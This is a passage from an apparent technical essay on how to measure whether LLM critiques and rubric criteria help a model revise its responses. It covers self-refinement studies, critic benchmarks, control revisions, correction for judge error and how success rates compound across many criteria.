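Self-Refine also had more outside help on its other tasks than the name suggests. For dialogue, the model gives feedback under headings such as "Engaging" and "User understanding". By choosing the worked examples in the prompts, the researchers had already told the model much of what to look for.

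The objection has less force when the criterion comes from outside. In the revise-and-recheck test, the reviser learns which requirement its response failed to meet, so it doesn't have to find the error itself. A model that left the research question out of the coffee talk only has to write a suitable one, which is well within its abilities.

Some criteria still leave the reviser with the problem that Huang and colleagues describe. A reviser given "Every calculation should be correct" knows that the failing response contains an error, but not where. Tyen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggle to find reasoning errors but can correct them once shown where they are. A critique can give the location, whereas a criterion written before anyone has seen the response usually can't.

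Telling a model that its response failed can help it revise, whatever the criterion. If a model learns that its answer to a four-option multiple-choice question was wrong, it can guess among the other three, with a one-in-three chance of being right. Without a control revision, a tester would credit that success to the criterion.

### Grading a critique by the revision

The self-refinement studies used feedback to improve responses. A researcher who instead uses the revision to grade the feedback has to assume that the reviser would have succeeded with good feedback.

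Madaan and colleagues' analysis of their results gives some support to the assumption that a failed revision reflects poor feedback. They read 70 cases from code optimization and mathematics, half of them successes and half failures. In 33% of the failures, the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%, or about two cases.

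In 33% of the successful revisions, the feedback was partly wrong and the model fixed the response anyway, so a good revision doesn't prove that the feedback was good. The assumption also fails when the reviser is weak. Vicuna-13B, a small model from 2023, often repeated its first output or invented a conversation, even when the researchers gave it the correct feedback.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built the *RealCritic* benchmark on this idea. Earlier benchmarks such as CriticBench asked a model to criticize a solution and say whether it was correct, and counted the critique as good if that verdict was right. To check this method, Tang and colleagues had graduate students in science and engineering read critiques of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The students judged 30.1% of the critiques to be poor, including some that correctly called a solution wrong but missed the real error.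 About 86% of the poor critiques came with a correct verdict, so the older method would have counted them as good.

In *RealCritic*, a model receives a question and a solution, criticizes the solution step by step, and then writes a corrected version. Its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. The 2,093 questions come from five mathematics datasets and three multiple-choice datasets. The model criticizes either its own solution or one the researchers supply. About half of the supplied solutions are correct, so a model that left them all unchanged would score about 50%.

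| Model | Solving the question directly (%) | After criticizing its own solution (%) | After criticizing a supplied solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Five of the six models did worse after criticizing their own solutions, which fits the finding of Huang and colleagues. The exception was o1-mini, the only one trained to reason at length before answering. Most of the losses came from two of the multiple-choice sets. On the five mathematics datasets, four of the five models that did worse overall stayed within about a point of their original accuracy. All six models date from 2024, so the table doesn't show what current models can do.

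With supplied solutions, every model beat the 50% baseline, by margins ranging from 5.1 points for GPT-4o to 15.6 for o1-mini. But the same model writes both the critique and the correction, so the score doesn't measure critiques alone. Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the supplied solution and solving the question themselves. Tang and colleagues anticipated this shortcut and wrote the prompt to discourage it. People checked a sample of 100 critiques and found that 98 followed the required procedure. However, a model can follow the procedure and still get its correction mostly from its own knowledge of the subject.

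In a further experiment, Tang and colleagues gave three of the models only incorrect solutions. Because the initial pass rate was zero, the share of solutions a model corrected is both its pass-rate gain and its actionability score. The models' average scores ranged from 37.5% to 41.5%. They corrected 74% to 85% of the wrong solutions to school-level word problems in the GSM8K dataset, but fewer than 20% of those in the two hardest mathematics datasets. These scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, because a model that can't solve an Olympiad problem is unlikely to correct a wrong solution to it.

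Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, separated the critic from the reviser. They trained models to compare two responses, critique both and choose the better one. With only two options, such a model can easily choose correctly for a bad reason. Even after training, the smaller of their two models gave an unreliable critique with 28% of its correct choices, when compared with human-written critiques.

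To test whether the critiques were useful, Li and colleagues gave them to two other models that they did not train, Qwen3-32B and Ministral3-14B. The test covered 1,164 tasks in mathematics, programming and general assistance. For each task, one of these models wrote eight responses, and the critic picked two of them and wrote a critique. The same model then wrote a final response, with instructions to change only what the critique called for. It saw the critique but not which of the two responses the critic chose. Critiques from *EnGRICH* improved the final responses over the model's direct answers more than critiques from three other training methods did.

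This is a fairer comparison than the one in *RealCritic* because every critic worked with the same two revisers and the same sets of eight responses. But the critic also chose which two responses to pass on, and picking good ones would raise the score even if the critiques were useless. Li and colleagues note that their measure includes this selection. Scoring the chosen responses before revision would have shown how much the critiques added.

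### From a critique to a criterion

A critique describes one response and can be wrong about it. In 94% of the failures that Madaan and colleagues studied, the feedback located the error wrongly or proposed an unsuitable fix. A criterion leaves the reviser to find the error and choose the fix, so a failed revision is much weaker evidence against a criterion than against a critique.

*Self-Refine* gives a rough idea of how much a model can improve a response without being told what is wrong with it. Its generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", could apply to almost any program, much as a criterion could. On code optimization, generic feedback produced 44% of the improvement that specific feedback produced over no feedback. On the other two tasks, it produced just over 70%. These results cover three tasks and use models from 2023, and newer models may need less help with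 the diagnosis.

A critique or a criterion may also contain the solution, as when the feedback on the slow program supplied the formula. If a criterion for that task were "the program should use the formula $n(n+1)/2$", almost any reviser could meet it by copying the formula, so the test would show little about whether the reviser could work out an improvement from a more general standard.

One revision may be enough to test a critique, because a critique applies to only one response. A criterion has to work for many responses, so its actionability score depends on which failing drafts the researchers collect.

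*RealCritic* also judges success differently, by comparing the corrected solution with an answer that was set before anyone wrote the critique. An irrelevant critique earns no credit by itself, because following it won't make a wrong answer right. The revise-and-recheck test judges the revision by the same criterion it is testing, so even an irrelevant criterion could get a perfect score. To find out whether following a criterion improves a response, researchers need a separate measure of quality, such as the physicians' criteria that Skalnes and colleagues used.

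## How much of the gain comes from the criterion and how much from the reviser

The actionability score counts every failing draft that passes after revision as a success for the criterion. Some of those drafts might have passed after any second attempt, and a different reviser might have repaired more or fewer drafts. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) investigated both possibilities for critiques, with the aim of training a critic to help one particular reviser with writing that has no answer key. A tester could use the same controls for criteria.

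### What a second attempt achieves without help

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote first responses to the requests in WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. These responses averaged 72.33 points. The same model then revised them under four conditions that differed only in the feedback. Kim and colleagues counted every revision, including any that made a response worse.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Score after revision | Gain |
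|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Critique of a different response | 72.88 | +0.55 |
| Critique of this response | 75.11 | +2.78 |

The generic critique was a fixed request to improve qualities such as correctness, clarity and relevance. For the third condition, the researchers shuffled their trained critic's critiques so that no response received the critique written for it.

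Revising with no critique produced 0.97 points of the 2.78-point gain, or 35%. The other 1.81 points, or 65%, came from having a critique of the response itself. That share is 64% with the generic critique as the baseline and 80% with the shuffled critiques, but the shuffled baseline is low because responses revised with irrelevant critiques scored 0.42 points lower than those revised with no critique. Kim and colleagues give no margins of error for these four scores. In a separate measurement, the first-response score had a standard deviation of only 0.08 points across three runs, so the 1.81 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.04-point difference between no critique and a generic one is too small to mean anything.

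The share also depends on which model writes the critiques. The critiques in the table came from an 8B critic trained for this reviser. When gpt-oss-120B, a much larger open model, wrote critiques without special training, the gain was 1.49 points. Subtracting the control's 0.97 points leaves 0.52, so about two-thirds of that gain would have happened without the critiques.

The criterion's share of a pass-rate gain may well be higher than 65%. WritingBench scores the whole response, so any improvement counts, but the revise-and-recheck test counts only a change in the verdict on one criterion. A reviser asked only to improve the coffee talk might tighten the prose and add a conclusion without stating a research question.

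In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for web pages, whose features can be tested. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B to write a page, criticize it and revise it, and another to write and revise without a critique. On the WebRise benchmark, the untrained model scored 30.2, the copy trained without critiques scored 40.0, and the copy trained with them scored 41.5. On WebGen-Bench, the scores were 23.5, 26.7 and 38.9, in the same order. Critiques therefore account for 13% of the total improvement on WebRise and 79% on WebGen-Bench.

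Most of that 79% came from better first drafts, not from the revision step. On WebGen-Bench, the copy trained with critiques scored 34.2 on its first drafts, compared with 22.6 for the other copy. Revision then added 4.7 points with a critique and 4.1 without one. On WebRise, it added 2.4 points with a critique and 4.4 without, perhaps because the better first drafts had fewer easy faults left. The better drafts that came from training with critiques are useful to a developer, but we can learn little from them about what a critique does for a given draft. To measure that, an experimenter has to keep the draft and the reviser the same, as Kim and colleagues did.

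### Larger critics and larger revisers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the size of the critic or the reviser matters more, using 1,000 WritingBench tasks and models from the Qwen and Llama families. In five comparisons, they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the first response and the reviser the same. In four others, they replaced a small reviser with a larger one and kept the first response and the critique the same. gpt-oss-120B rated each critique without seeing the revision, and separately rated how well the revision followed the critique. The table gives the average change from using the larger model, on a ten-point scale.

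| Change | Rating of the critique | How well the revision followed it | Improvement in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger critic | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Larger reviser | Same critique | +1.29 | +0.39 |

The judge rated the larger critics' critiques more highly in all five comparisons, but those critiques improved the response by at most 0.15 points more than the smaller critics' did. With the same critique, the larger revisers improved the response by at least 0.31 points more than the smaller ones did.

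One request was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The 8B critic suggested local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger part, and the 8B reviser made most of them. The 32B critic proposed a redesign in which the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending would work together. The reviser adopted a few of the symbols but never connected the rival to the climax. The judge scored the 32B critique higher than the 8B critique, 9.00 to 8.33, but scored the revision based on it lower for following the critique, 3.50 to 8.75.

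Something similar happened when a user requested a love poem of 12 to 16 lines. The larger critic recommended varied line lengths, a progression through the seasons and a quiet ending. The reviser produced 17 lines and finished with another cosmic declaration. Kim and colleagues selected these cases because the better-rated critique led to a less faithful revision, so the cases show how this can happen but not how often.

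Criteria can also differ in how much revision they require. "The talk should end with a takeaway" calls for a local change. "The opening, evidence and conclusion should develop a single idea" is arguably a better standard for a talk, but meeting it may require rewriting the whole draft. A low score with a small reviser could mean only that the reviser can't coordinate so many changes.

The comparison of revisers includes no revisions made without a critique. A larger model may improve a small model's response simply because it writes better, so some of the 0.39 points might have appeared without any feedback. The larger revisers did follow the critiques much more closely, which suggests that they also made better use of them. Having each reviser revise without a critique would show how much of the improvement came from that better use.

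### Asking a judge to assign the credit

To train their critic, Kim and colleagues needed to reward critiques for the improvements they caused. They proposed TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A judge reads the request, the first response, the critique and the revision together, and gives a rating from 1 to 10 on each of four questions:

- Is the critique accurate, specific, important and actionable?
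- Does the revision follow it?
- Did the response improve on the issue that the critique raised?
- Do the critique and the revision stay faithful to the request?

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which it decides afresh rather than by averaging the four ratings. Only this score is used as the reward. The judge is prompted to give a low score if the response improved for reasons unrelated to the critique, and to penalize overly long revisions.

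In training, the critic writes four critiques of one response, and the reviser makes a separate revision with each. If critique $i$ receives a score of $r_i$, its training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}$$

(This $A_i$ is unrelated to the actionability score $A$.) Training makes critiques that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

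The critic trained on TAIScore produced the gain of 2.78 points. A critic rewarded only for how good its critiques looked produced 1.90, and one rewarded only when the revision was better than the first response produced 2.11. The reviser gained 0.97 points with no critique, and subtracting that leaves 1.81, 0.93 and 1.14, respectively. By that measure, critiques from the TAIScore critic added nearly twice as much as those from the critic rewarded for how good its critiques looked.

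gpt-oss-120B was the judge throughout training. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 of the revisions again, four for each of 200 requests. The two judges agreed on a best critique for 89.5% of the requests, counting a match whenever their top choices overlapped, ties included. When both judges preferred one critique in a pair, they preferred the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings therefore do not depend heavily on which of these judges produced them.

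Even so, a judge can only infer from the text whether the critique caused an improvement, because it doesn't see what the reviser would have written without the critique. If the reviser adds a rival to the story, as the critique suggested, the judge will probably credit the critique, although the reviser might have added a rival on any second attempt. A control revision directly tests whether the critique made the difference.

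### A controlled test for criteria

Control revisions matter more for comparing criteria than for ranking critiques of a single response. All four critiques in a training group share the same starting response and reviser, so subtracting the score of a no-critique revision would lower all four results equally and leave their order unchanged. Each criterion has its own standard for passing, so a revision made without the criterion may pass some more often than others. For example, a second attempt at the coffee talk might often make it livelier but rarely add a research question, so the control can change which criterion ranks higher.

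A controlled version of the revise-and-recheck test would take a set of failing drafts and treat each draft in four ways:

- Recheck it without revising it, to see how often the judge changes its verdict on identical text.
- Revise it without the criterion, to see what a second attempt achieves by itself.
- Revise it with an unrelated criterion, to see whether any specific instruction would help.
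- Revise it with the criterion being tested.

Net actionability is the pass rate with the criterion minus the pass rate of the revision without it:

$$A_{\text{net}} = A_{\text{with criterion}} - A_{\text{without criterion}}$$

Suppose 100 drafts of academic talks fail the criterion "The talk should state a clear research question" and another 100 fail "The talk should be engaging".

| Treatment | Drafts that pass: research question | Drafts that pass: engaging |
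|---|---|---|
| Recheck without revision | 5 | 12 |
| Revise without the criterion | 30 | 70 |
| Revise with an unrelated criterion | 26 | 64 |
| Revise with the criterion | 88 | 90 |

The research-question criterion has an ordinary actionability score of 0.88 and a net score of 0.58, while "engaging" has 0.90 and 0.20. Most of the dull drafts passed on a second attempt with or without the criterion, but most of the drafts without a research question passed only when the reviser had the criterion. With 100 drafts, the estimate of 0.58 is fairly rough. If 60 drafts passed only with the research-question criterion and 2 passed only without it, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.10 either way.

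The reviser should learn from the control prompt that the response fails some requirement, but not which one, because merely knowing of a failure can help. The unrelated criterion should be one that the draft also fails, so that the prompt remains true.

The control adds few revisions. A draft that fails eleven criteria needs eleven revisions for the ordinary test, and one more revision, made without a criterion, can serve as the control for all eleven. A tester could repeat each revision to reduce the effect of chance, as Meng and colleagues did by making three revisions for every critique and averaging the results.

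Net actionability has a ceiling, like the pass-rate gain. In the invented example, the score for "engaging" could not have exceeded 0.30, because 70 drafts passed without the criterion. Dividing each net score by its ceiling gives 0.83 for the research question and 0.67 for "engaging", a much smaller gap than between the net scores themselves. A low net score can therefore mean that most revisions pass without the criterion, even if the reviser can easily follow it.

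Two experiments described earlier give a rough idea of the range. Rubric-based feedback beat independent new attempts by 37 points in the work by Yen and colleagues. Adding the criterion to the prompt produced a 90-point gain in *RuACT*, which used only criteria that the model had repeatedly failed. Neither experiment compared revisions of the same draft with and without the criterion, so these differences only approximate net actionability.

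A tester can also separate what a criterion requires from how it is worded. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), a study of machine translation, keeps the reviser and the first translation fixed and varies the feedback. Another model rewrites the feedback, changing its form or amount of detail but preserving the score, the main issue and the recommendation. The same design applied to criteria would show whether a low score calls for clearer wording or a different requirement.

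### Why EvalAgent's revisers scored alike

On the web-derived criteria, the three models that Wadhwa and colleagues tested had actionability scores between 0.74 and 0.79, although Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker than the other two overall. The scores were probably close partly because each model revised its own drafts. Llama's first drafts failed 53% of the criteria and GPT-4o's failed 43%. Llama's extra failures were probably easy ones that a better writer would have avoided and even a weak reviser could fix.

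An invented example shows how this can hide a real difference. A strong model's drafts fail 10 easy criteria and 30 hard ones. It repairs all the easy failures and 21 of the hard ones, for a score of 31/40, or 0.78. A weak model's drafts fail 30 easy criteria and the same 30 hard ones. It repairs 27 of the easy failures and 18 of the hard ones, for a score of 45/60, or 0.75. If the strong model had revised the weak model's drafts and repaired failures at the same rates, it would have scored 51/60, or 0.85.

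Revisers can differ greatly in how often they succeed, even when they start from the same drafts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave models up to eight chances to bring a text to an exact word count while keeping certain phrases. After each attempt, a program reported the current and target word counts, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded on 76.2% of the tasks, Gemma 2 9B on 33.8%, Qwen3-14B on 17.1% and GLM-4 9B on 12.9%. Starting from GLM's drafts, Llama succeeded on 85.4% and GLM on 8.3%.

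Size alone did not explain these results, since Qwen3-14B is larger than Llama 3.1 8B. Another Qwen model, with 30 billion parameters, typically left the word count unchanged when the program requested anything from cutting 10 words to adding 20. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on about 99% of tasks or more across three types of constraint, so this kind of test would barely separate the best current models.

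Wadhwa and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B, as their weakest reviser. Its skill at following exact feedback may be another reason it kept up with Claude and GPT-4o, though success with word counts doesn't guarantee success with criteria about content.

The type of criterion probably matters too. Adding a section on grooming to a puppy guide requires only knowledge that all three models had. Each revision also had to meet only one criterion, and weaker models have more trouble meeting several in the same draft.

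### Ten criteria at once

A small difference in how often revisers meet each criterion can become a large difference in how often a draft meets all of them. A reviser that meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time has a $0.90^{10}$, or 0.35, chance of meeting all ten. At 98%, the chance is $0.98^{10}$, or 0.82.

The same calculation gives a larger gap between EvalAgent's revisers than their actionability scores do. On the web-derived criteria, the pass rate after editing was 0.90 for Claude and 0.86 for Llama. At these rates, Claude's revision would meet all of ten criteria 35% of the time, and Llama's 22%. For the average web-derived list of 22 criteria, the figures would be 10% and 4%. These are extrapolations, since no draft in the experiment had to meet the whole list.

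Multiplying the rates assumes that whether a draft meets one criterion has no bearing on whether it meets another. A reviser that meets each of the ten criteria 90% of the time could meet all ten in as many as 90% of drafts, if its failures all fell on the same drafts, or in none, if each criterion failed on a different tenth of them. With a 98% rate on each criterion, the range narrows to between 80% and 98%.

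*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested the assumption on 15 models. Each prompt contained 1 to 12 constraints, such as a number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and a program checked every one. The correlation between failures on two constraints averaged 0.067, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always fail together. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, two that depended on the number of sentences had a correlation of about 0.5.

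Even when constraints are nearly independent, multiplying a success rate averaged over different models can give the wrong rate for meeting all of them. With eight constraints, the models met each one 40.7% of the time on average and all eight 5.7% of the time, but 0.407 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. The average combines strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, and the strong models probably account for most of the complete successes. The calculation is safer for a single reviser working on drafts and criteria of similar difficulty.

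Vasileva also found that models met each constraint less often as the number of constraints grew. On average, each additional constraint reduced the individual pass rate to 92.2% of its previous level. For Claude 4.7 Opus, the figure was 97.7%. If a reviser's 90% pass rate declined at that slower rate, it would be 73% with ten criteria, and the chance of meeting all ten would be 4% instead of 35%. These figures are only illustrative, because the result comes from first attempts at mechanical constraints rather than revisions. Still, testing criteria one at a time could seriously overstate how well a reviser would handle the whole rubric.

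*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of responses followed all five of their instructions when checked by a program, close to the 59% expected if each instruction were followed 90% of the time. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figure was 82%, so a lenient judge can hide much of the drop that comes from combining instructions.

Models fix only some of their failures when they revise their own responses. When Vasileva had three models check and revise their output, the share of responses that met every constraint rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus.

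How much compounding matters depends on the task. A confidentiality agreement that misses one required term may be useless, but a talk that meets nine of its ten criteria may still be very good.

### When the criterion is meant for one reviser

A developer might reply that dependence on the reviser is a merit of the test. If the criteria are for training one model, the test should measure whether that model can use them, and a score averaged over other models could be misleading.

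Kim and colleagues provide some support for this with an experiment on matching critics to revisers. They trained three critics from the same starting model with the same method, but with a different reviser for each. They then used each critic to help train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B revised its responses using the critiques, and the researchers trained it to prefer the revisions that a judge considered better than the originals. The gains below are in the score of Qwen3-8B's first responses after this training, so they are not comparable with the 2.78 points from direct revision.

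| Reviser the critic had trained with | Gain for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.63 |

The matched critic did best, but the others still achieved 63% and 76% of its gain. Much of what a critic learns with one reviser is therefore useful to another. The untrained gpt-oss-120B critic produced a gain of 3.08 points in the same process, so training a small critic for the wrong reviser was worse than using a large general-purpose one.

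The experiment can't fully separate the effect of training a critic with a mismatched reviser from the effect of training it with a weaker one. Both mismatched revisers were smaller than Qwen3-8B, so the critics trained with them may have learned less because these revisers carried out fewer suggestions. Testing all three critics on Llama-3.2-3B as well would help settle this, because the critic trained with that model should do best there if matching is what matters.

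Even a developer who cares about only one model must account for how training changes it. Kim and colleagues alternated between training the critic and training the reviser for three rounds, which raised the final WritingBench score from 75.96 to 76.72. On 50 requests, human annotators preferred the alternating version's responses 36 times and the single-stage version's 5 times, and most of the rest were ties.

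*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gives stronger evidence for keeping feedback up to date. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B as an agent in four environments, including a simulated online shop and a simulated science laboratory, with help from a critic. The agent's typical mistakes changed as it learned. Freezing the critic lowered the final score from 90.03 to 83.60 in the shop and from 82.88 to 68.58 in the laboratory. Standard training without a critic scored 79.14 in the laboratory, higher than training with the frozen critic.

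A criterion can become outdated in the same way. Once the model routinely includes a research question, a criterion requiring one has few failures left to repair, and a criterion that was too hard at the start may now be within reach. The developer would need to repeat the test with new drafts as training progresses.

The developer's reply doesn't cover a rubric for comparing several models. Scores from a single reviser would favor criteria that model can meet, which could bias the comparison toward it. If every model revised the same failing drafts and had its own control revision, the results would show which criteria are useful to all of them and which suit only one.

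## Whether a pass from the judge means the criterion was met

The actionability score counts drafts that the judge first fails and then passes, and either verdict can be wrong. The score can therefore include a draft that already met the criterion, if the judge wrongly failed it, or a revision that still doesn't meet the criterion, if the judge wrongly passed it.

### What chance error does to the score

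Suppose a judge reads 100 first drafts, 60 of which actually meet the criterion. The judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, whether or not the draft meets the criterion.

| | Drafts that meet the criterion | Drafts that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Judge passes | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Judge fails, then passes on a fresh reading | 5.4 | 3.6 | 9 |

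The 42 failing drafts go to a reviser, which returns them all unchanged. The judge then reads them again, and its errors are independent of its errors on the first reading. It passes 90% of the 6 good drafts and 10% of the 36 bad ones, for a total of 9 out of 42. The test would give the criterion an actionability score of 0.21 even though the reviser changed nothing.

Chance error also lowers the highest score a reviser can get. If the reviser repairs a share $r$ of the 36 bad drafts and spoils none of the good ones, the judge passes $9 + 28.8r$ of the 42 drafts. Scores would therefore range from 0.21 for a reviser that repairs nothing to 0.90 for a perfect one.

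When both error rates equal $e$, the score for unrevised drafts has a simple form:

$$A_0 = \frac{e(1-e)}{1-I}$$

The numerator is the share of all drafts that the judge fails once and then passes, and it doesn't depend on how many drafts are good. The denominator is the share that the judge fails at first, so chance error inflates the score most on criteria that drafts rarely fail.

Wadhwa and colleagues did not measure how often the single judge in their EvalAgent experiment was wrong, so the 10% random error rate used here is only an illustration. Claude's initial pass rate was 0.51 on the web-derived criteria and 0.77 on the criteria from instruction decomposition. With that error rate, a judge that reread the failing responses without any revision would pass 18% of them in the first group and 39% in the second. The published scores after revision were 0.79 and 0.58. Under the same assumption,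 Claude would have fixed about 85% of the responses that truly failed in the first group and 37% in the second, so judge error would have hidden much of the difference between the two lists.

### Why a second reading repeats the first mistake

If a judge erred independently on 10% of its readings, two readings would agree 82% of the time. Real judges' repeated verdicts agree much more often. In tests for *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini judged the same responses eight times with sampling randomness left on, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria. But its agreement with experts was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.581 on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs. Most of its mistakes must therefore recur each time it judges the same response.

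A judge that misreads a draft tends to misread it the same way again. If it doesn't recognize "I began to wonder whether my third espresso was paying for itself" as a research question, it will probably miss it on every reading. A judge rereading unchanged drafts would therefore pass far fewer than 21% of them.

But the reviser might replace the espresso line with "Research question: do researchers who drink more coffee publish more papers?" The judge would then pass a talk that had met the criterion all along, and the apparent repair would be as false as one produced by chance. Rechecking the unrevised draft would not reveal this, but revising it without the criterion might, because any rewording could remove the phrase that misled the judge.

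### Correcting the score

If a judge's errors are independent, taking the majority of three readings reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. In the example above, a second vote would then pass about 7% of the failing drafts instead of 21%. But a vote can't correct a mistake that the judge makes on all three readings, so it would do little for a judge as consistent as GPT-5 mini.

A sample that people have checked can correct recurring errors as well. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let $q_1$ be the share of good texts that the judge passes, $q_0$ the share of bad texts that it fails, and $\hat p$ its observed pass rate. The estimated true pass rate is

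$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, $\hat p$ is 0.58 and both $q_0$ and $q_1$ are 0.90, which gives 0.48/0.80 = 0.60, the true value. People estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ by labeling some texts that the judge has also read. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, the judge passes 30% of the texts, with $q_0$ at 0.7 and $q_1$ at 0.9. About 200 labeled texts then make the 95% interval less than 0.1 wide, assuming the judge has read a very large number of texts. To save labels, Lee and colleagues start with a small pilot, such as ten good and ten bad texts, to estimate which error rate contributes more uncertainty, and use most of the remaining labels to measure that rate.

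The formula needs error rates that hold for the texts being scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of rates to compare two models without a reason to think that the judge treats both alike. The same applies to comparing first drafts with revisions. Suppose that the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad first drafts and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and that it passes 70% of revisions. If its error rates are the same for revisions, the corrected pass rate is 75%. But revisers may write sentences that merely resemble what the criterion requires. If this leads the judge to wrongly pass 40% of bad revisions, while it still wrongly fails 10% of good ones, the corrected rate is 60%. A tester should therefore have people label samples of both first drafts and revisions.

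The correction also becomes unstable with a poor judge. As $q_0 + q_1$ approaches 1, the judge passes good and bad texts at nearly the same rate, and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

### Faults that the reviser and the judge both miss

A reviser and a judge may also share a weakness. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, looked for such weaknesses by planting faults in good responses, so they knew what a real repair had to change.

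The researchers started with o3's responses to 500 hard requests, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each. One version reversed a cause and its effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number for a wrong one, and one inverted a piece of logic. For example, one version removed the condition from an instruction to delete inactive users from a database, so it would have deleted every user. People checked 64 of the altered responses and found that 92% were actually wrong. In a smaller sample of creative writing, only 59% were, so the main results leave out that category, even though it is the kind of work for which people most need criteria.

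Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty responses with and without simulated user feedback. The strongest feedback explained how to fix the fault, the next strongest only described the fault, and the weakest only indicated that something was wrong ("Nope.").

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. For this task the judge saw the conversation, the revision and the strongest feedback, even when the reviser had received weaker feedback or none.

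| Reviser | No feedback | That something is wrong | What is wrong | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

The two middle columns come from a smaller sample. A separate breakdown for Gemini 3 Flash gives 81.7% without feedback, 84.9% when the model was told only that something was wrong, and 90.9% when it was told what was wrong. In both sets of figures, telling the model only that something is wrong helps a little, so a control revision should include that information.

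Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained about a response. Feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

In the other judging task, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between two revisions of the same response, one made with feedback and one without, or declared a tie. It saw the conversation up to the user's request and the two revisions in random order, but not the feedback. The informative pairs are those in which, according to the first task, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault.

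| Faults | Reviser | Pairs | Judge preferred the repaired response | Judge preferred the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could detect the planted faults in simpler comparisons. When it compared an original response with its faulty version, it preferred the original 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of fault. Those two texts differed in little besides the fault. Two revisions differ in many places, and the ones made without feedback contained more changes of style. Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose the more polished response even though it still contained the fault.

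Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models have trouble judging repairs they could not have made themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. Gemini 3 Flash chose the repaired response 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault without feedback, and 72.2% when it could fix the fault only with feedback. Qwen3-8B also judged its own pairs less accurately than Gemini 3.1 Pro did (67.6% against 80.8%).

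These results could reflect a shared blind spot or, more simply, faults that are hard for every model to find. Having a judge from an unrelated family compare the same pairs would help to separate the two explanations. An early run with another reviser, GPT-OSS-20B, went much better, with the judge choosing the repaired response 95.2% of the time. However, that run covered only about 400 responses, and the reviser was weaker than the judge and came from a different company.

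The 34% for real complaints should be treated with more caution than the 54.6% for planted faults. People who checked the judge's verdicts from the first task agreed with them closely on planted faults (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24). Those verdicts determined which 215 real pairs the 34% is based on, so some of the pairs probably don't contain one repaired and one unrepaired response. In those pairs, the judge's choice may have been reasonable.

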